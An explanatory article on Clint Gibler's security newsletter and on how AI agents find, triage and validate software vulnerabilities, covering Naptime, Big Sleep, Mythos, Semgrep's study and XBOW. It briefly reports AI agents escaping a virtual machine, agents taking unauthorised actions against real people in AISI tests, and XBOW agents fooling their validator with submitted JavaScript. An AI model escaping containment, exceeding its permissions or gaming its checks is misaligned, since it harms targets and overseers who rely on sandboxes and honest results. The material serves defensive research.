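# Clint Gibler on AI vulnerability discovery and LLM-assisted hacking

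## Who Clint Gibler is and how his newsletter works

Clint Gibler is a computer security researcher who writes tl;dr sec, a free weekly newsletter that summarizes new security research for software security professionals. Much of that research now concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can find flaws in software, confirm that they are real, turn them into attacks and help fix them. Gibler also works in the industry he covers. He was at the code-scanning company Semgrep until 2026 and has worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, since then.

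Gibler has a PhD in computer science from the University of California, Davis, and was a research director at the security consultancy NCC Group, according to a 2025 speaker biography from BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco. He then became head of security research at r2c, the start-up that created Semgrep and later took its name. Panther, a security software company that had him on its podcast, described his goal there as secure defaults with lightweight enforcement. This means programmers get building blocks that are safe unless deliberately misused, and a scanner flags code that misuses them.

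He left after about six years. In June 2026, he told readers in tl;dr sec issue #332, *I've Joined OpenAI, fwd:cloudsec, AWS Well Architected Supply Chain Security*, that he had joined OpenAI to lead its cybersecurity efforts alongside Mike Aiello, a former chief technology officer of the security firm Secureworks. He wrote that he had not been looking for a job when an OpenAI recruiter approached him. He hoped to "work for the security industry, at OpenAI", and promised that the newsletter would continue and would still cover good work from OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

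Gibler has always written the newsletter alongside another job. In tl;dr sec's 300th issue, *Security Headcount Ratios + Hiring Plan, MCP Security, Compliance*, he estimated that each issue took 10 to 20 hours, or 3,000 to 6,000 hours in total over about six years. He also said he felt unable to do his best at either Semgrep or the newsletter while doing both. He first delayed an issue to the following week in September 2026, after more than 340 issues, because of the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and an event for security executives. *Newsletter*, the site's archive page, lists issue #354 for November 12, 2026, and gives the readership as more than 90,000. tl;dr sec's *Authors* page gave the same figure in 2025, so it is probably rounded and rarely updated.

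### The life of a flaw

Gibler writes for professionals and rarely stops to define his terms. One invented flaw is enough to introduce most of them.

Suppose a free software library called picread opens image files, and thousands of programs, from web browsers to photo albums, rely on it. An image file begins with its width and height. Picread multiplies the two numbers to work out how much memory to set aside, at one byte per pixel, and then copies the pixels in. But it stores the result in 32 bits, which can hold at most 4,294,967,295. If the width is listed as 65,536 and the height as 65,537, the result is slightly too large. It rolls over like a car's odometer, and picread sets aside only 65,536 bytes. The first row of pixels fills that space, and the second overwrites other data the program was keeping in memory.

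This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something it should not allow. Anyone who can get a victim to open an image can overwrite part of the memory on the victim's computer. The flaw is a *zero-day* as long as picread's maintainers (the programmers who look after it, often unpaid) do not know about it or have not fixed it.

*Static analysis* and *fuzzing* are two ways to find the bug. Static analysis searches the source code without running it. A simple rule might flag every place where picread multiplies two numbers from a file and uses the result as a memory size. A more elaborate version, taint analysis, follows outside input from where it enters the program to where it could do harm, and checks whether anything cleans it on the way. Fuzzing ignores the code's meaning and feeds picread millions of generated or damaged images until one makes it crash.

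A language model can read the code much as a human reviewer would, and it can also operate the older tools. A model that works in a loop, running commands and acting on the results, is called an *agent*. The software around it, called the *harness* or scaffolding, gives the model its tools, assigns picread's files to separate runs and checks the output. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits had the model GPT-5.5-Cyber build a complete fuzzing lab in less than a day as part of *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's programme for securing open-source software. The firm estimated that doing this by hand would take at least several weeks.

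Some of the resulting reports will be wrong. An agent might flag the same multiplication in a neighbouring function, where an earlier line already rejects any image more than 10,000 pixels on a side. The numbers can't grow large enough to roll over, so the report is a *false positive*. *Triage* means sorting the real reports from the false ones, and the serious from the minor.

The finder can settle the argument with a *proof of concept*, in this case a small image file that reliably crashes picread. An *exploit* takes advantage of the flaw. Its author arranges the pixels so that the overwritten memory makes picread run the attacker's commands. This can be far harder than causing a crash, because modern operating systems have several defences against such attacks.

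A responsible finder then tells the maintainers privately. If the flaw is in a company's product, the company may have a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. AI has strained these programmes. Gibler wrote in tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Technical Report, AWSHound, OWASP Agentic Skills Top 10* (August 2026) that plausible-sounding but worthless reports were overwhelming the bounty platforms, while good researchers waited for replies. Some finders publish without telling the vendors. tl;dr sec's *Autonomous Vulnerability Hunting, GuardDog 3.0, Are Bug Bounties Cooked?* describes an anonymous researcher, "bikini", who released more than 130 proofs of concept and write-ups this way.

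Picread's maintainers add a line that checks the multiplication and release a new version. The flaw also receives a *CVE*, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Anyone can now compare the old code with the new and find the flaw. But the browser's developers still have to adopt the new picread, operating system distributors have to package it, and users have to install the update. While some machines are still unpatched, the publicly known flaw is called an *N-day* (or one-day).

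In the September 2026 tl;dr sec issue *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*, Gibler summarised an experiment by Artem Dinaburg of Trail of Bits, who asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, a simulated computer meant to isolate whatever runs inside it. He reported that the agent escaped three times, once through a catalogued flaw whose fix had not yet reached Dinaburg's version of Linux.

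### How an issue is built

An issue opens with a personal note on a subject such as a film, a conference or the traffic after a firework display. The items follow under headings such as "AppSec", "Cloud Security" and "AI + Security", with jokes and music at the end. A typical item has a linked title, the names of the people who did the work, a dense summary and sometimes quotations. Gibler follows some items with his own comment, marked with a light-bulb emoji.

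Issue #323 of tl;dr sec, *Anthropic Mythos, Security Program Politics, Vulnerability Research is Cooked*, has a good example of Gibler's summaries. It covers Anthropic's April 2026 account of how Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, could find and exploit software flaws. According to the summary, Anthropic's researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and had the model rate each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain bugs. They set many copies to work in parallel on the likeliest files, asked for a proof of concept wherever a copy found something, and then had the model triage the results. A thousand such runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost about $20,000 and turned up one critical bug and several dozen other findings. Gibler follows the summary with long quotations from Anthropic.

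Under "See also", Gibler links to people who were less satisfied. The safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf objected that Anthropic had not compared the model with existing tools, discussed false positive rates or detailed how much of the checking humans did. Alex Matrosov thought that the market underrated the gap between finding a bug and proving that someone can exploit it. Gibler's own comment, marked with a light bulb, comes after these links. He calls the post "great" and "detailed", but says he would have liked to know more about the model's costs, its false positive rate, and the amount and cost of human involvement.

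The item combines three kinds of statement that carry different weight: Anthropic's $20,000 figure, Khlaaf's complaint about missing comparisons, and Gibler's own comment. Gibler vouches for neither of the first two, and his comment under the light bulb offers mild praise and asks for three numbers. The item also omits a comparison from Anthropic's original post. In an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. That omission is a good reason to check the primary study whenever a number matters.

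The light bulb doesn't mark all of Gibler's opinions, since some appear in the summaries. In the same issue, he calls an essay by the security researcher Thomas Ptacek "excellent" before summarising it, and adds no comment afterwards. He calls a great many write-ups great. tl;dr sec's *On Accepting Sponsors*, an undated statement of the newsletter's values, commits it to being kind and to acting as a "cheerleader for others". His requests for missing information are rarer and usually more informative about the work.

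Inclusion in the newsletter is not usually an endorsement, according to the same statement: "We generally do not endorse companies or products." Gibler picks items for their technical merit, includes work by his employer's competitors, and leaves the judgement to readers. He concedes that he cannot be fully unbiased, because his interests and the people he meets affect what he comes across.

Companies pay tl;dr sec for blurbs under the heading "Sponsor" and for short links marked with an asterisk. Its terms give advertisers no influence over the rest of the issue, which may feature a competitor's new tool or an article critical of the sponsor. Gibler usually adds a friendly line beneath the blurb. In #323, below an advertisement from Root, which supplies security patches for older versions of software, he wrote that such patches could save some companies weeks or months of developers' time.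 The terms rule out any official endorsement, and it makes sense to treat the friendly line as part of the advertisement. A sponsor's work can also appear without the label. The September issue with the virtual machine experiment carried a paid blurb from Datadog, which sells monitoring software, and also included the company's research on password attacks as an ordinary item.

### Two employers

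Gibler's salary has come from two companies with a direct stake in his subject, so the date of a comment matters.

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), which Gibler co-wrote, tested two AI coding agents on the kind of work Semgrep's own products do. Semgrep sells static analysis, scanners for vulnerable dependencies and leaked passwords, and AI that helps with triage and fixes. An agent that finds flaws unaided threatens a static analysis business, but a company that already sells AI triage can also build such an agent into its product. When Gibler covered the study in tl;dr sec's *AI Code Analysis, AWS Detection Engineering, Anthropic Threat Intel Report*, he named two Semgrep researchers "and yours truly" as its authors. He introduced other work from the company with the words "My colleagues at Semgrep".

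OpenAI's interest is plainer, because it sells models and, increasingly, security products built on them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reported the November 5 launch of a model for finding and patching vulnerabilities. News that AI finds dangerous flaws quickly and cheaply helps OpenAI sell such a model to defenders. Gibler now promotes some of this work. A week after announcing the move, he invited readers of tl;dr sec's *Perplexity's Bumblebee, Evading Cloud Logging, AI Vuln Hunting Spec* to a live session about Daybreak, OpenAI's plan for equipping defenders, and said the session would probably cover "new security product stuff we're shipping".

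He has also been open about the new job. In July he wrote that "my team at OpenAI is hiring". In August, in tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face Incident Black Hat Talk, CSS Bomb in your Inbox*, he cited the experience of "the security researchers on my team at OpenAI" while commenting on an intricate attack on the website software WordPress. That month, in tl;dr sec's *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin', Agentic Incident Response Notebooks*, he also warned readers not to take his offhand remarks for OpenAI policy.

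He does not repeat the disclosure in every item. tl;dr sec's *Figma's Agentic Detection, Agent Identity, Uber's Agent-(E)DR* summarises an essay in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, urges companies to strengthen their defences at once. Gibler agrees, "from my vantage point", but does not say what that vantage point is, so a new subscriber might not know.

Individual comments give mixed evidence on whether either job has slanted his coverage. The August issue with the warning about offhand remarks covered tests by AISI, the British government's AI institute, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol for 2. "17 actions vs 2", Gibler remarked, with an eyes emoji. His summary gives a total of 122 test runs but no breakdown by model, so the two counts cannot show which model misbehaves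 more often. But in tl;dr sec #332, the issue that announced his new job, he disagreed with the AI labs' sales pitch. He wrote that the labs try to convince people that the model is all they need, while security vendors say it is all in the scaffolding. He thought that both mattered, along with the prompts and how much the user is willing to spend.

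## How AI systems find unknown flaws in code

In early 2024, published evidence suggested that language models were bad at finding flaws. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from Meta, a model received the full source code of a small program and had to give one input that would break it. The model could not write out its reasoning or run the program before answering. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on the tests for buffer overflows, the kind of flaw picread has.

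Glazunov and Brand (2024), two researchers on Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, objected that people find flaws differently, by reading some code, forming a suspicion, testing it and revising it. In June 2024 they described Naptime, a harness that lets a model work the same way. It gives the model four tools. A code browser shows the source of any function and lists the places that use it. A Python interpreter does exact arithmetic and builds input files. A debugger runs the program on an input and can pause it at any line to show the values in memory. A reporter lets the model announce that it has succeeded or is giving up.

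On picread, for example, the model might open the function that reads the image header and identify the multiplication as one whose result might roll over if the image is large. It would then write a short Python script that produces a file with a width of 65,536 and a height of 65,537, and run picread on that file in the debugger. If nothing happens, it can pause the program just before the multiplication to check whether the numbers reached it. An earlier function may have rejected the file because its first few bytes were wrong, in which case the model would correct the script and try again.

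Glazunov and Brand built the test programs with AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it touches memory it shouldn't, so an overflow that might otherwise go unnoticed causes a crash. When the model reports success, a separate controller checks that the crash really happens. The researchers had hoped a model would consider several theories within one attempt, but it did this inefficiently. So they ran up to 20 independent attempts of at most 16 steps each and used the automatic check to identify any that worked.

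GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests rose to 0.71 with a single attempt and 1.00 with ten. Extra attempts alone explain little of this increase, since the model reached only 0.20 in 20 attempts with Meta's original prompt. On a second set of tests, which covered more complex memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo initially scored 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that an unexpected character could crash some of the test programs before the intended flaw came into play. After they removed this unintended shortcut, the score fell to 0.55.

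The test programs were also small, and every one contained a flaw. The two wrote that much of real security research is finding the right places to look, and they thought models would have to improve substantially before they affected a researcher's daily work. Models have since improved that much. The systems that followed differ mainly in how they decide where to look.

### Narrowing the search

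One way to find an unknown flaw is to start from a bug that somebody has already fixed. Programmers often make the same mistake in several places and repair only the one they hear about. Attackers search for the remaining ones, called variants. Google Project Zero and Google's AI lab DeepMind developed Naptime into Big Sleep, an agent that also searches for variants. For Big Sleep's first large real-world test, in 2024, Project Zero collected recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine. It gave the agent each change with the programmer's note on it and asked for related problems in the current code.

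In the successful run, the model Gemini 1.5 Pro started from a change to the way SQLite plans certain queries. It tried a modified version of the test that came with the change, but the test failed because this copy of SQLite lacked an add-on. It then looked for a built-in feature that would reach the same code, chose one that generates series of numbers, and a few steps later had a query that crashed the program. The bug was slightly different from the one it had been looking for. SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero but uses −1 for the row's ID. One function didn't handle that exception. It subtracted 1 and used the result, −2, as a position in a list, so it wrote to memory before the start of the list. The agent explained the cause precisely after the crash, though its theory had been vague until then.

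SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day Google reported it, before it reached an official release. Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software. The team also checked whether an ordinary fuzzer would have caught the flaw. The usual fuzzing set-up left out the number-series feature, and a more suitable set-up found nothing in 150 hours of processor time. Even so, the team thought a fuzzer tailored to the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep.

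By 2025, Big Sleep had found a critical use-after-free flaw in ANGLE, a graphics library in Google's Chrome browser. In this type of flaw, a program keeps using memory after releasing it. Gibler called the find "impressive" in tl;dr sec #295 because of the target. Chrome is hardened, heavily reviewed and constantly fuzzed, government hackers target it, and its bugs earn large bounties. A flaw that survives all this is probably hard to find, which supports Gibler's judgment but doesn't show how much the search cost or how many false alarms it produced.

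The same issue covered Slice, a tool by Caleb Gross that narrows the search with static analysis. Gross tested it on a use-after-free that another researcher had already found in the Linux kernel. A deliberately loose search produced 1,722 candidates. A second program fetched the code around each one and dropped those with overly long chains of function calls, which left 217. A small language model cut these to nine, which a larger one analyzed in detail. Slice found the flaw in all ten runs, for less than $4 a run. This was easier than finding something new, since Gross knew what type of bug he was looking for. Gibler highly recommended Gross's post and predicted that giving models the right code, or direct access to static analysis, was "going to be Big".

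AI systems can also work alongside fuzzers. The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked teams to build systems that find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. One entrant, Team Atlanta, found a less serious bug in SQLite in the 2024 round, which prompted Google to try Big Sleep on SQLite.

The leading entries combined the two techniques. A fuzzer can try inputs very quickly, but a program that expects a strictly structured file immediately rejects nearly all of them. A language model can read the code that rejects them and write inputs that get through. The fuzzer then tries thousands of variations on those inputs, and a crash confirms that there is a flaw. By DARPA's count, the finalists in August 2025 found 54 of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws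 that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11 such flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. Team Atlanta won, and Trail of Bits came second.

### Searching everywhere

In an essay that Gibler called "excellent", Thomas Ptacek argued that "a scarcity of elite attention" had long protected most software. The few people able to find and exploit difficult flaws spent their time on targets such as Chrome and left databases and printers alone. Models have already learned the documented types of bug and are good at matching patterns, so they can examine all software equally closely. In 2026, the AI labs began publishing results on that scale.

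tl;dr sec's *AI is Eating Security, BSidesSF & RSA, Claude Finds Firefox 0-days*, from March, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them as high severity, which makes the result sturdier than a lab's own count. Gibler thought the write-up "pretty cool" and then listed what he still didn't know, including the total cost, the false positive rate and the time people had spent on triage.

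He was more critical of OpenAI in the same issue. Its Codex Security tool had reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings in 30 days, and he compared this to publishing the raw output of a scanner. OpenAI also said that false positives had fallen by more than half. Gibler pointed out that this might mean a drop from tens of thousands to thousands, and asked whether humans had checked the findings at all. His questions were fair, though he worked at Semgrep, which sells competing products.

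That week, Gibler held up research by Scott Behrens and Justice Cassel of Netflix as an example. They compared several ways of organising agents and published each one's cost, precision (the share of its reported flaws that are real) and recall (the share of real flaws it catches). They also released code for repeating the tests.

Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview followed in April. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 and searched the highest-rated files first. In picread, the code that reads image headers might get a 5 and a list of colour names a 1. Each parallel copy of the model was given a different promising file, because copies left to choose for themselves might all search the same part of the code.

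The thousand runs on OpenBSD cost about $20 each, which is very little for a capable reviewer's close reading of one file. But nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed, so the realistic price of the critical bug and the several dozen lesser findings is the full $20,000. Anthropic reported that the oldest flaw Mythos had found was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security.

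More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched when Anthropic published, so it couldn't describe them without helping attackers. Instead, it published hashes of its reports on some of them. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a document, and changing even one letter of the document produces a different string. Once a flaw is fixed, Anthropic can release its report and anyone can confirm that it matches the hash. Gibler liked the idea. The hashes show that Anthropic had written the reports by April, but readers can't check whether the reports are right until they are released.

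To measure accuracy, Anthropic relied on 198 reports that its contractors reviewed by hand. According to tl;dr sec, the contractors agreed exactly with Mythos's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level in 98%. If that held for the remaining findings, Anthropic wrote, it would have more than a thousand further critical vulnerabilities. Gibler still had reason to ask for a false positive rate, because agreement about severity doesn't measure it.

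Heidy Khlaaf's complaint that there was no comparison with existing tools is more damaging. Unless someone spends a similar sum running fuzzers and static analysis on the same OpenBSD code, it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the model. Google made a small comparison of this kind for SQLite in 2024. The 27-year-old bug suggests that older methods missed something, but it is only one bug.

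Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software. According to tl;dr sec's *AWS Pathfinding Labs, Running Codex Safely at OpenAI, Glasswing Updates*, Anthropic announced that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. Gibler concluded that this number came from Mythos's own findings and severity ratings, before any human triage, and added that triage on that scale takes a huge amount of work. One partner, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, reported 2,000 bugs and a better false positive rate than human testers. Gibler asked what that rate was. He announced his move to OpenAI two issues later, but he had made the same objection to OpenAI's numbers in March.

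Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects is more informative. It found 6,202 flaws that Anthropic estimated to be high or critical in severity. Six independent security firms had checked 1,752 of them and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical, so more than a quarter of the reports described a real flaw but overstated its severity. The false-positive rate of about one in ten is low, which partly answers Gibler and Khlaaf. The severity ratings were much less accurate than the 198 earlier reports had suggested. If the unchecked reports resemble the checked ones, about 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws would still be high or critical.

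The largest single result came from OpenAI on November 4. Its *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated pipeline that searched the Linux kernel. "Scout" and "analyst" agents look for flaws, and later stages validate them, assess whether an attacker could exploit them and write patches. One run confirmed 948 local privilege escalation vulnerabilities, which let someone with an ordinary account on a computer gain full ("root") control of it. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, put the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw and reported that the agents, using an unreleased model, had built a working root exploit for every one. A working exploit is much stronger evidence than a severity rating, because running it shows whether an attacker can take over the machine.

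Some of the 948 flaws may not have been new. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, noted that people were publicly discussing a third of them. If those discussions came before OpenAI's run, the pipeline found about 630 unknown flaws, at nearly $1,900 each. The $1.2 million total covers only use of the model, not the staff who built the pipeline.

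The day after OpenAI's announcement, Gibler (2026) named issue #353 after it and put the figure 948 in the subtitle. He worked for OpenAI by then, but the security and technology press covered the story the same day, and it would have been an obvious lead for any security newsletter.

### New kinds of flaw

Most of the bugs described so far are new examples of known types, such as overflows and use-after-frees. Security researchers occasionally discover a new type, and sceptics have doubted that a language model could do the same.

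Devansh Batham, whose essay Gibler summarised in #323, thinks that this overrates human novelty. One of his examples is HTTP request smuggling. Many websites pass visitors' requests from a front server to a back server over a shared connection. The HTTP standard has more than one way to mark where a request ends, so an attacker can write a request whose end the two servers place differently. The back server then treats the leftover part as the start of the next visitor's request. Batham breaks this down into three ingredients that researchers already knew: an ambiguous standard, two programs that interpret it differently, and a security assumption about where messages end. He argues that most novel research is "creative recombination within a known search space", which models are increasingly good at.

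Gibler thought this made "an interesting case" that models with good harnesses will find new classes of vulnerability. But breaking a discovery into its known ingredients afterwards is easier than making it. Those ingredients can be combined in an enormous number of ways, nearly all of them useless, and Batham's examples don't show that a model can pick out the few that work.

James Kettle, director of research at the web security company PortSwigger, tried it on this same family of attacks, which he calls HTTP desync attacks. *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* (Hughes, 2026) says that Kettle had already spent four years researching them. He built his research process into an autonomous system, the HTTP Terminator. According to the podcast Risky Business, it generates and tests tens of thousands of possible techniques, and has found some that Kettle hadn't thought of. Kettle reports in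 *Can AI do novel security research?* that the resulting attacks compromised banks, security products and government infrastructure. Gibler put Kettle's question in the title of issue #346 in September.

Kettle's answer is yes, and his evidence from live websites is hard to dismiss. But that evidence supports a narrower claim than Batham's, because the new techniques belong to a family of attacks that people had already discovered and that Kettle knew extremely well. The system also depended on being able to test its ideas, as Naptime did, and a single prompt would not have been enough. Kettle told Risky Business that the most powerful part was what he calls the discovery cascade, in which one unexpected result becomes the starting point for the next search.

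## Checking whether the reported flaws are real

Kettle's system could test its ideas on live servers and discard the ones that failed, but an agent that only writes reports leaves that testing to someone else. For the study that Romain Gaucher, Vasilii Ermilov and Gibler published at Semgrep in September 2025, the company's researchers checked every report by hand and found that most were wrong.

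The study used 11 real, actively developed open-source web applications written in Python, with more than 800,000 lines of code in total. The team avoided deliberately insecure training applications and other common practice targets because models have probably read both their code and the published solutions. It tested two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4 model and OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini. Each agent searched each application once for each of six types of flaw.

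In the short prompt, a supposed core developer of the application told the agent that someone had reported "several" vulnerabilities of the given type, and asked it to find, explain and fix them all. This wording may have encouraged false reports, since it presented the flaws as real whether or not they existed.

The agents produced 445 reports. Claude Code was right in 46 of its 330 reports (14%) and Codex in 21 of its 115 (18%). About 20 of the real flaws were serious. The study's "true positive rates" are these percentages, which measure precision, the share of reports that were real, though the term usually means recall. Nobody knew how many flaws the applications contained, so the team couldn't measure how many the agents had missed.

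The Claude Code runs cost $114, or about $2.50 per real flaw, excluding the cost of checking about seven reports for every real flaw. If an engineer who costs $100 an hour needed half an hour per report, checking all 330 reports would take 165 hours and cost $16,500. The total would then be about $360 per real flaw, with the model accounting for less than 1% of it.

This is why Gibler keeps asking other companies for their false positive rates, but he left Semgrep's out of his own newsletter. He wrote in tl;dr sec #295 that the agents could find real vulnerabilities "with a simple prompt and no scaffolding" and that they struggled with some types of flaw, but he didn't include the 14% or the 18%.

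### Access control and injection

The results varied a great deal by type of flaw:

| Type of flaw | What an attacker does | Claude Code: real reports | Codex: real reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication bypass | Gets in without logging in properly | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) | Changes an ID number in a request to open someone else's data | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
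| Path traversal | Uses a crafted file name to reach files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| SQL injection | Enters text that becomes part of a database command | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | Makes the server fetch an address of the attacker's choice | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
| Cross-site scripting (XSS) | Enters text that runs as code in another visitor's browser | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |

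According to Semgrep, the agents were good at understanding context but bad at following data. To spot an IDOR, which is a missing access check, a reviewer has to understand, for example, that a page shows private invoices and notice that the code doesn't check whose invoice it is. Finding an SQL injection means tracing a visitor's text through several functions and files to the database, which is the kind of tracing taint analysis was designed for. An agent that overlooks a step that cleans the text will report a flaw that isn't there.

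The explanation is plausible, but the numbers support it less than they seem to. Ten of the 13 real IDORs Claude Code found came from a single application, where all ten of its IDOR reports were correct. On the other ten applications, only 3 of its 49 IDOR reports were correct. It also did worse on authentication bypass, another access-control flaw, than on cross-site scripting. Codex found no real IDORs.

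IDOR reports were also hard to check because many looked correct and came with credible fixes. The researchers had to try most of them on running applications, and a large share turned out to be false. Some other false reports were harmless advice, such as rewriting a database query that was already safe, but a few of the proposed fixes would have broken working code.

### Different answers each time

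The researchers also ran Claude Code three times on the same application with the same prompt, which asked it to find IDORs. It reported 3 flaws, then 6, then 11, and the lists only partly overlapped. Ten of its reports on this application had been real, so the run that reported three must have missed at least seven. This comparison gives a limited indication of how many flaws were missed, which the study couldn't otherwise measure.

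The team blamed the size of the code. Models become less reliable at retrieving details as their input grows, which engineers call context rot. An agent also replaces its earlier work with a summary to make room, and the summary can omit the name of an important function. The team didn't test this explanation.

Inconsistency also causes practical problems. Many companies use tracking software that marks a flaw as fixed once a scan stops reporting it. If an agent misses the flaw on Tuesday and finds it again on Wednesday, the developers get a second ticket for the same flaw. Repeating the scan finds more real flaws, but each repetition costs money and adds reports to check.

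Both models are now well out of date. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* describes a newer test with 275 possible IDORs in four codebases. A human reviewer labelled each possible IDOR, so the test can measure recall. In Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), Claude Code with the newer Opus 4.8 scored 32% on this kind of test, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 scored 39%, and Semgrep's own pipeline scored between 53% and 61%.

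These are F1 scores, calculated as twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. An agent that is right in 80% of its reports but finds only 20% of the flaws scores 32%, the same as an agent with 32% precision and 32% recall. A buyer therefore can't tell from the score alone how many false alarms to expect.

Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) attributes much of its pipeline's lead to finding the right places to look. Models working alone missed up to 90% of endpoints, the addresses at which an application accepts requests, so the pipeline first lists them using conventional analysis. Semgrep sells this pipeline and so has an interest in the result, but the result is consistent with the difficulty the older agents had with large codebases.

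Other evidence suggests that precision has improved much more sharply. Willison (2026) quotes Mozilla's account of using Mythos Preview on Firefox, which has a section headed "Suddenly, the bugs are very good". Mozilla wrote that only a few months earlier, AI-generated reports to open-source projects had mostly been known as "unwanted slop", easy to produce but slow to answer. Outside firms also confirmed 90.6% of the reports they checked from Anthropic's open-source scan. That is far above 14%, but the targets, the types of flaw and the harness all differed, so the better model can't explain the whole increase.

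### Filters and proofs

A very accurate reviewer can still produce mostly false alarms. Dolan-Gavitt (2025), in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, explained why with a medical example that also applies to code. If one function in 10,000 is vulnerable and a model judges any function correctly 99% of the time, it will probably flag the vulnerable one. It will also flag about 100 of the 9,999 safe ones, so only about 1% of its reports will be real.

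One remedy is to remove most of the safe code before the model assesses the rest. Caleb Gross built Slice, the tool that cut 1,722 candidates to nine, after reading about an experiment by Sean Heelan. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes finding a new flaw in the Linux kernel with OpenAI's o3 model and no harness. He had also tested o3 on a flaw he already knew about. The model found it in 8 of 100 runs, reported no flaw in 66 and produced 28 false reports. When he gave it more of the surrounding code, it found the flaw in one of 100 runs.

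In *slice*, Gross, writing as noperator, looked for the same known flaw, a use-after-free. The standard rules of CodeQL, a static analysis tool, didn't find it. He attributed this to the rules being tuned to keep false alarms low, so he wrote his own, much looser rule. A small model then did most of the sorting. It only had to decide whether the program can really reach the later use after releasing the memory, and whether it is the same piece of memory both times.

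The larger GPT-5 then analyzed what an attacker would have to do to trigger each of the remaining nine and kept only the right one. The whole process took about seven minutes. In one of the ten repeat runs, Slice also reported a second flaw, which Gross hadn't yet checked.

Slice succeeded in ten of ten runs, far more consistently than o3's 8 in 100, but it also used a newer model, GPT-5. Any of these filters can discard a real flaw, and a test with one known flaw can't show how often that happens.

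The other remedy is to demand evidence that safe code can't produce. Andy Gill's system, which Gibler covered in tl;dr sec #336 in July 2026, uses Claude Code to hunt for flaws in Windows and macOS software. Every finding goes into what Gill calls a hallucination bin and leaves only if it meets four conditions. It needs a working proof of concept. The proof must work again on a clean virtual machine, which rules out a crash caused by leftovers from earlier experiments. An attacker must be able to exploit the crash. An ordinary user must be able to trigger it, since an administrator already controls the computer.

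Gill also keeps a searchable record of past crashes and dead ends so that later searches don't repeat them. His reported finds include two CVEs in the standard library of the programming language Go. Gibler called Gill's post "fantastic" and praised its reasoning about the design. Gibler worked for OpenAI by then, and Gill's system ran on a competitor's product.

Gill's conditions are strict, and some real flaws will fail them because proving a flaw can be much harder than noticing it. That strictness is probably worthwhile for someone hunting alone, but a company checking its own code might prefer to see the doubtful cases too.

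### How XBOW checks its findings

XBOW, a start-up founded by Oege de Moor, has done the most advanced public work on automatically proving that reported flaws are real. Its tool attacks running web applications, often without seeing their source code. Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a researcher there, warned that letting an agent run commands doesn't by itself stop false reports. In one of his examples, an agent trying to break into another machine made a quoting mistake in a command and read the password file on its own machine instead.

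XBOW therefore has the agent supply evidence, which ordinary code with no AI in it checks. If XBOW controls a copy of the target, it can hide a long random string, called a canary, where outsiders shouldn't be able to read it. An agent that returns the string has almost certainly broken in, because it couldn't have guessed the string.

XBOW can't plant anything on somebody else's website, so the check depends on the type of flaw. For cross-site scripting, the agent supplies a web address, and the checking program opens it in an automated browser to see whether the agent's code runs. For SQL injection, the agent can supply two requests that should make the database pause, one for one second and the other for five. The program sends both and times the replies.

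The agents sometimes fooled the checker because that was easier than breaking the website. The first check for cross-site scripting didn't require an ordinary web address, so one agent submitted a line of JavaScript instead, which the browser ran without needing a flaw in the site. Dolan-Gavitt's team had to close such loopholes one by one.

Some flaws, such as IDORs, are also hard to check this way. A program can confirm that one user saw another's record, but it may not be able to determine whether the record was supposed to be private. Even a canary can produce a false positive when an application, such as the software on a home storage device, intentionally lets its users read every file.

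Flaws still had to be reported after they were checked. When XBOW attacked applications from the public software library Docker Hub, it reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of about 650 more issues. Dolan-Gavitt said the hardest part to automate was finding the maintainers and sending them the reports. Non-AI checks have since appeared elsewhere. Gibler (2026) led issue #348, in October, with Google's PageBreak, an AI web scanner "with deterministic validation".

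### First place on HackerOne

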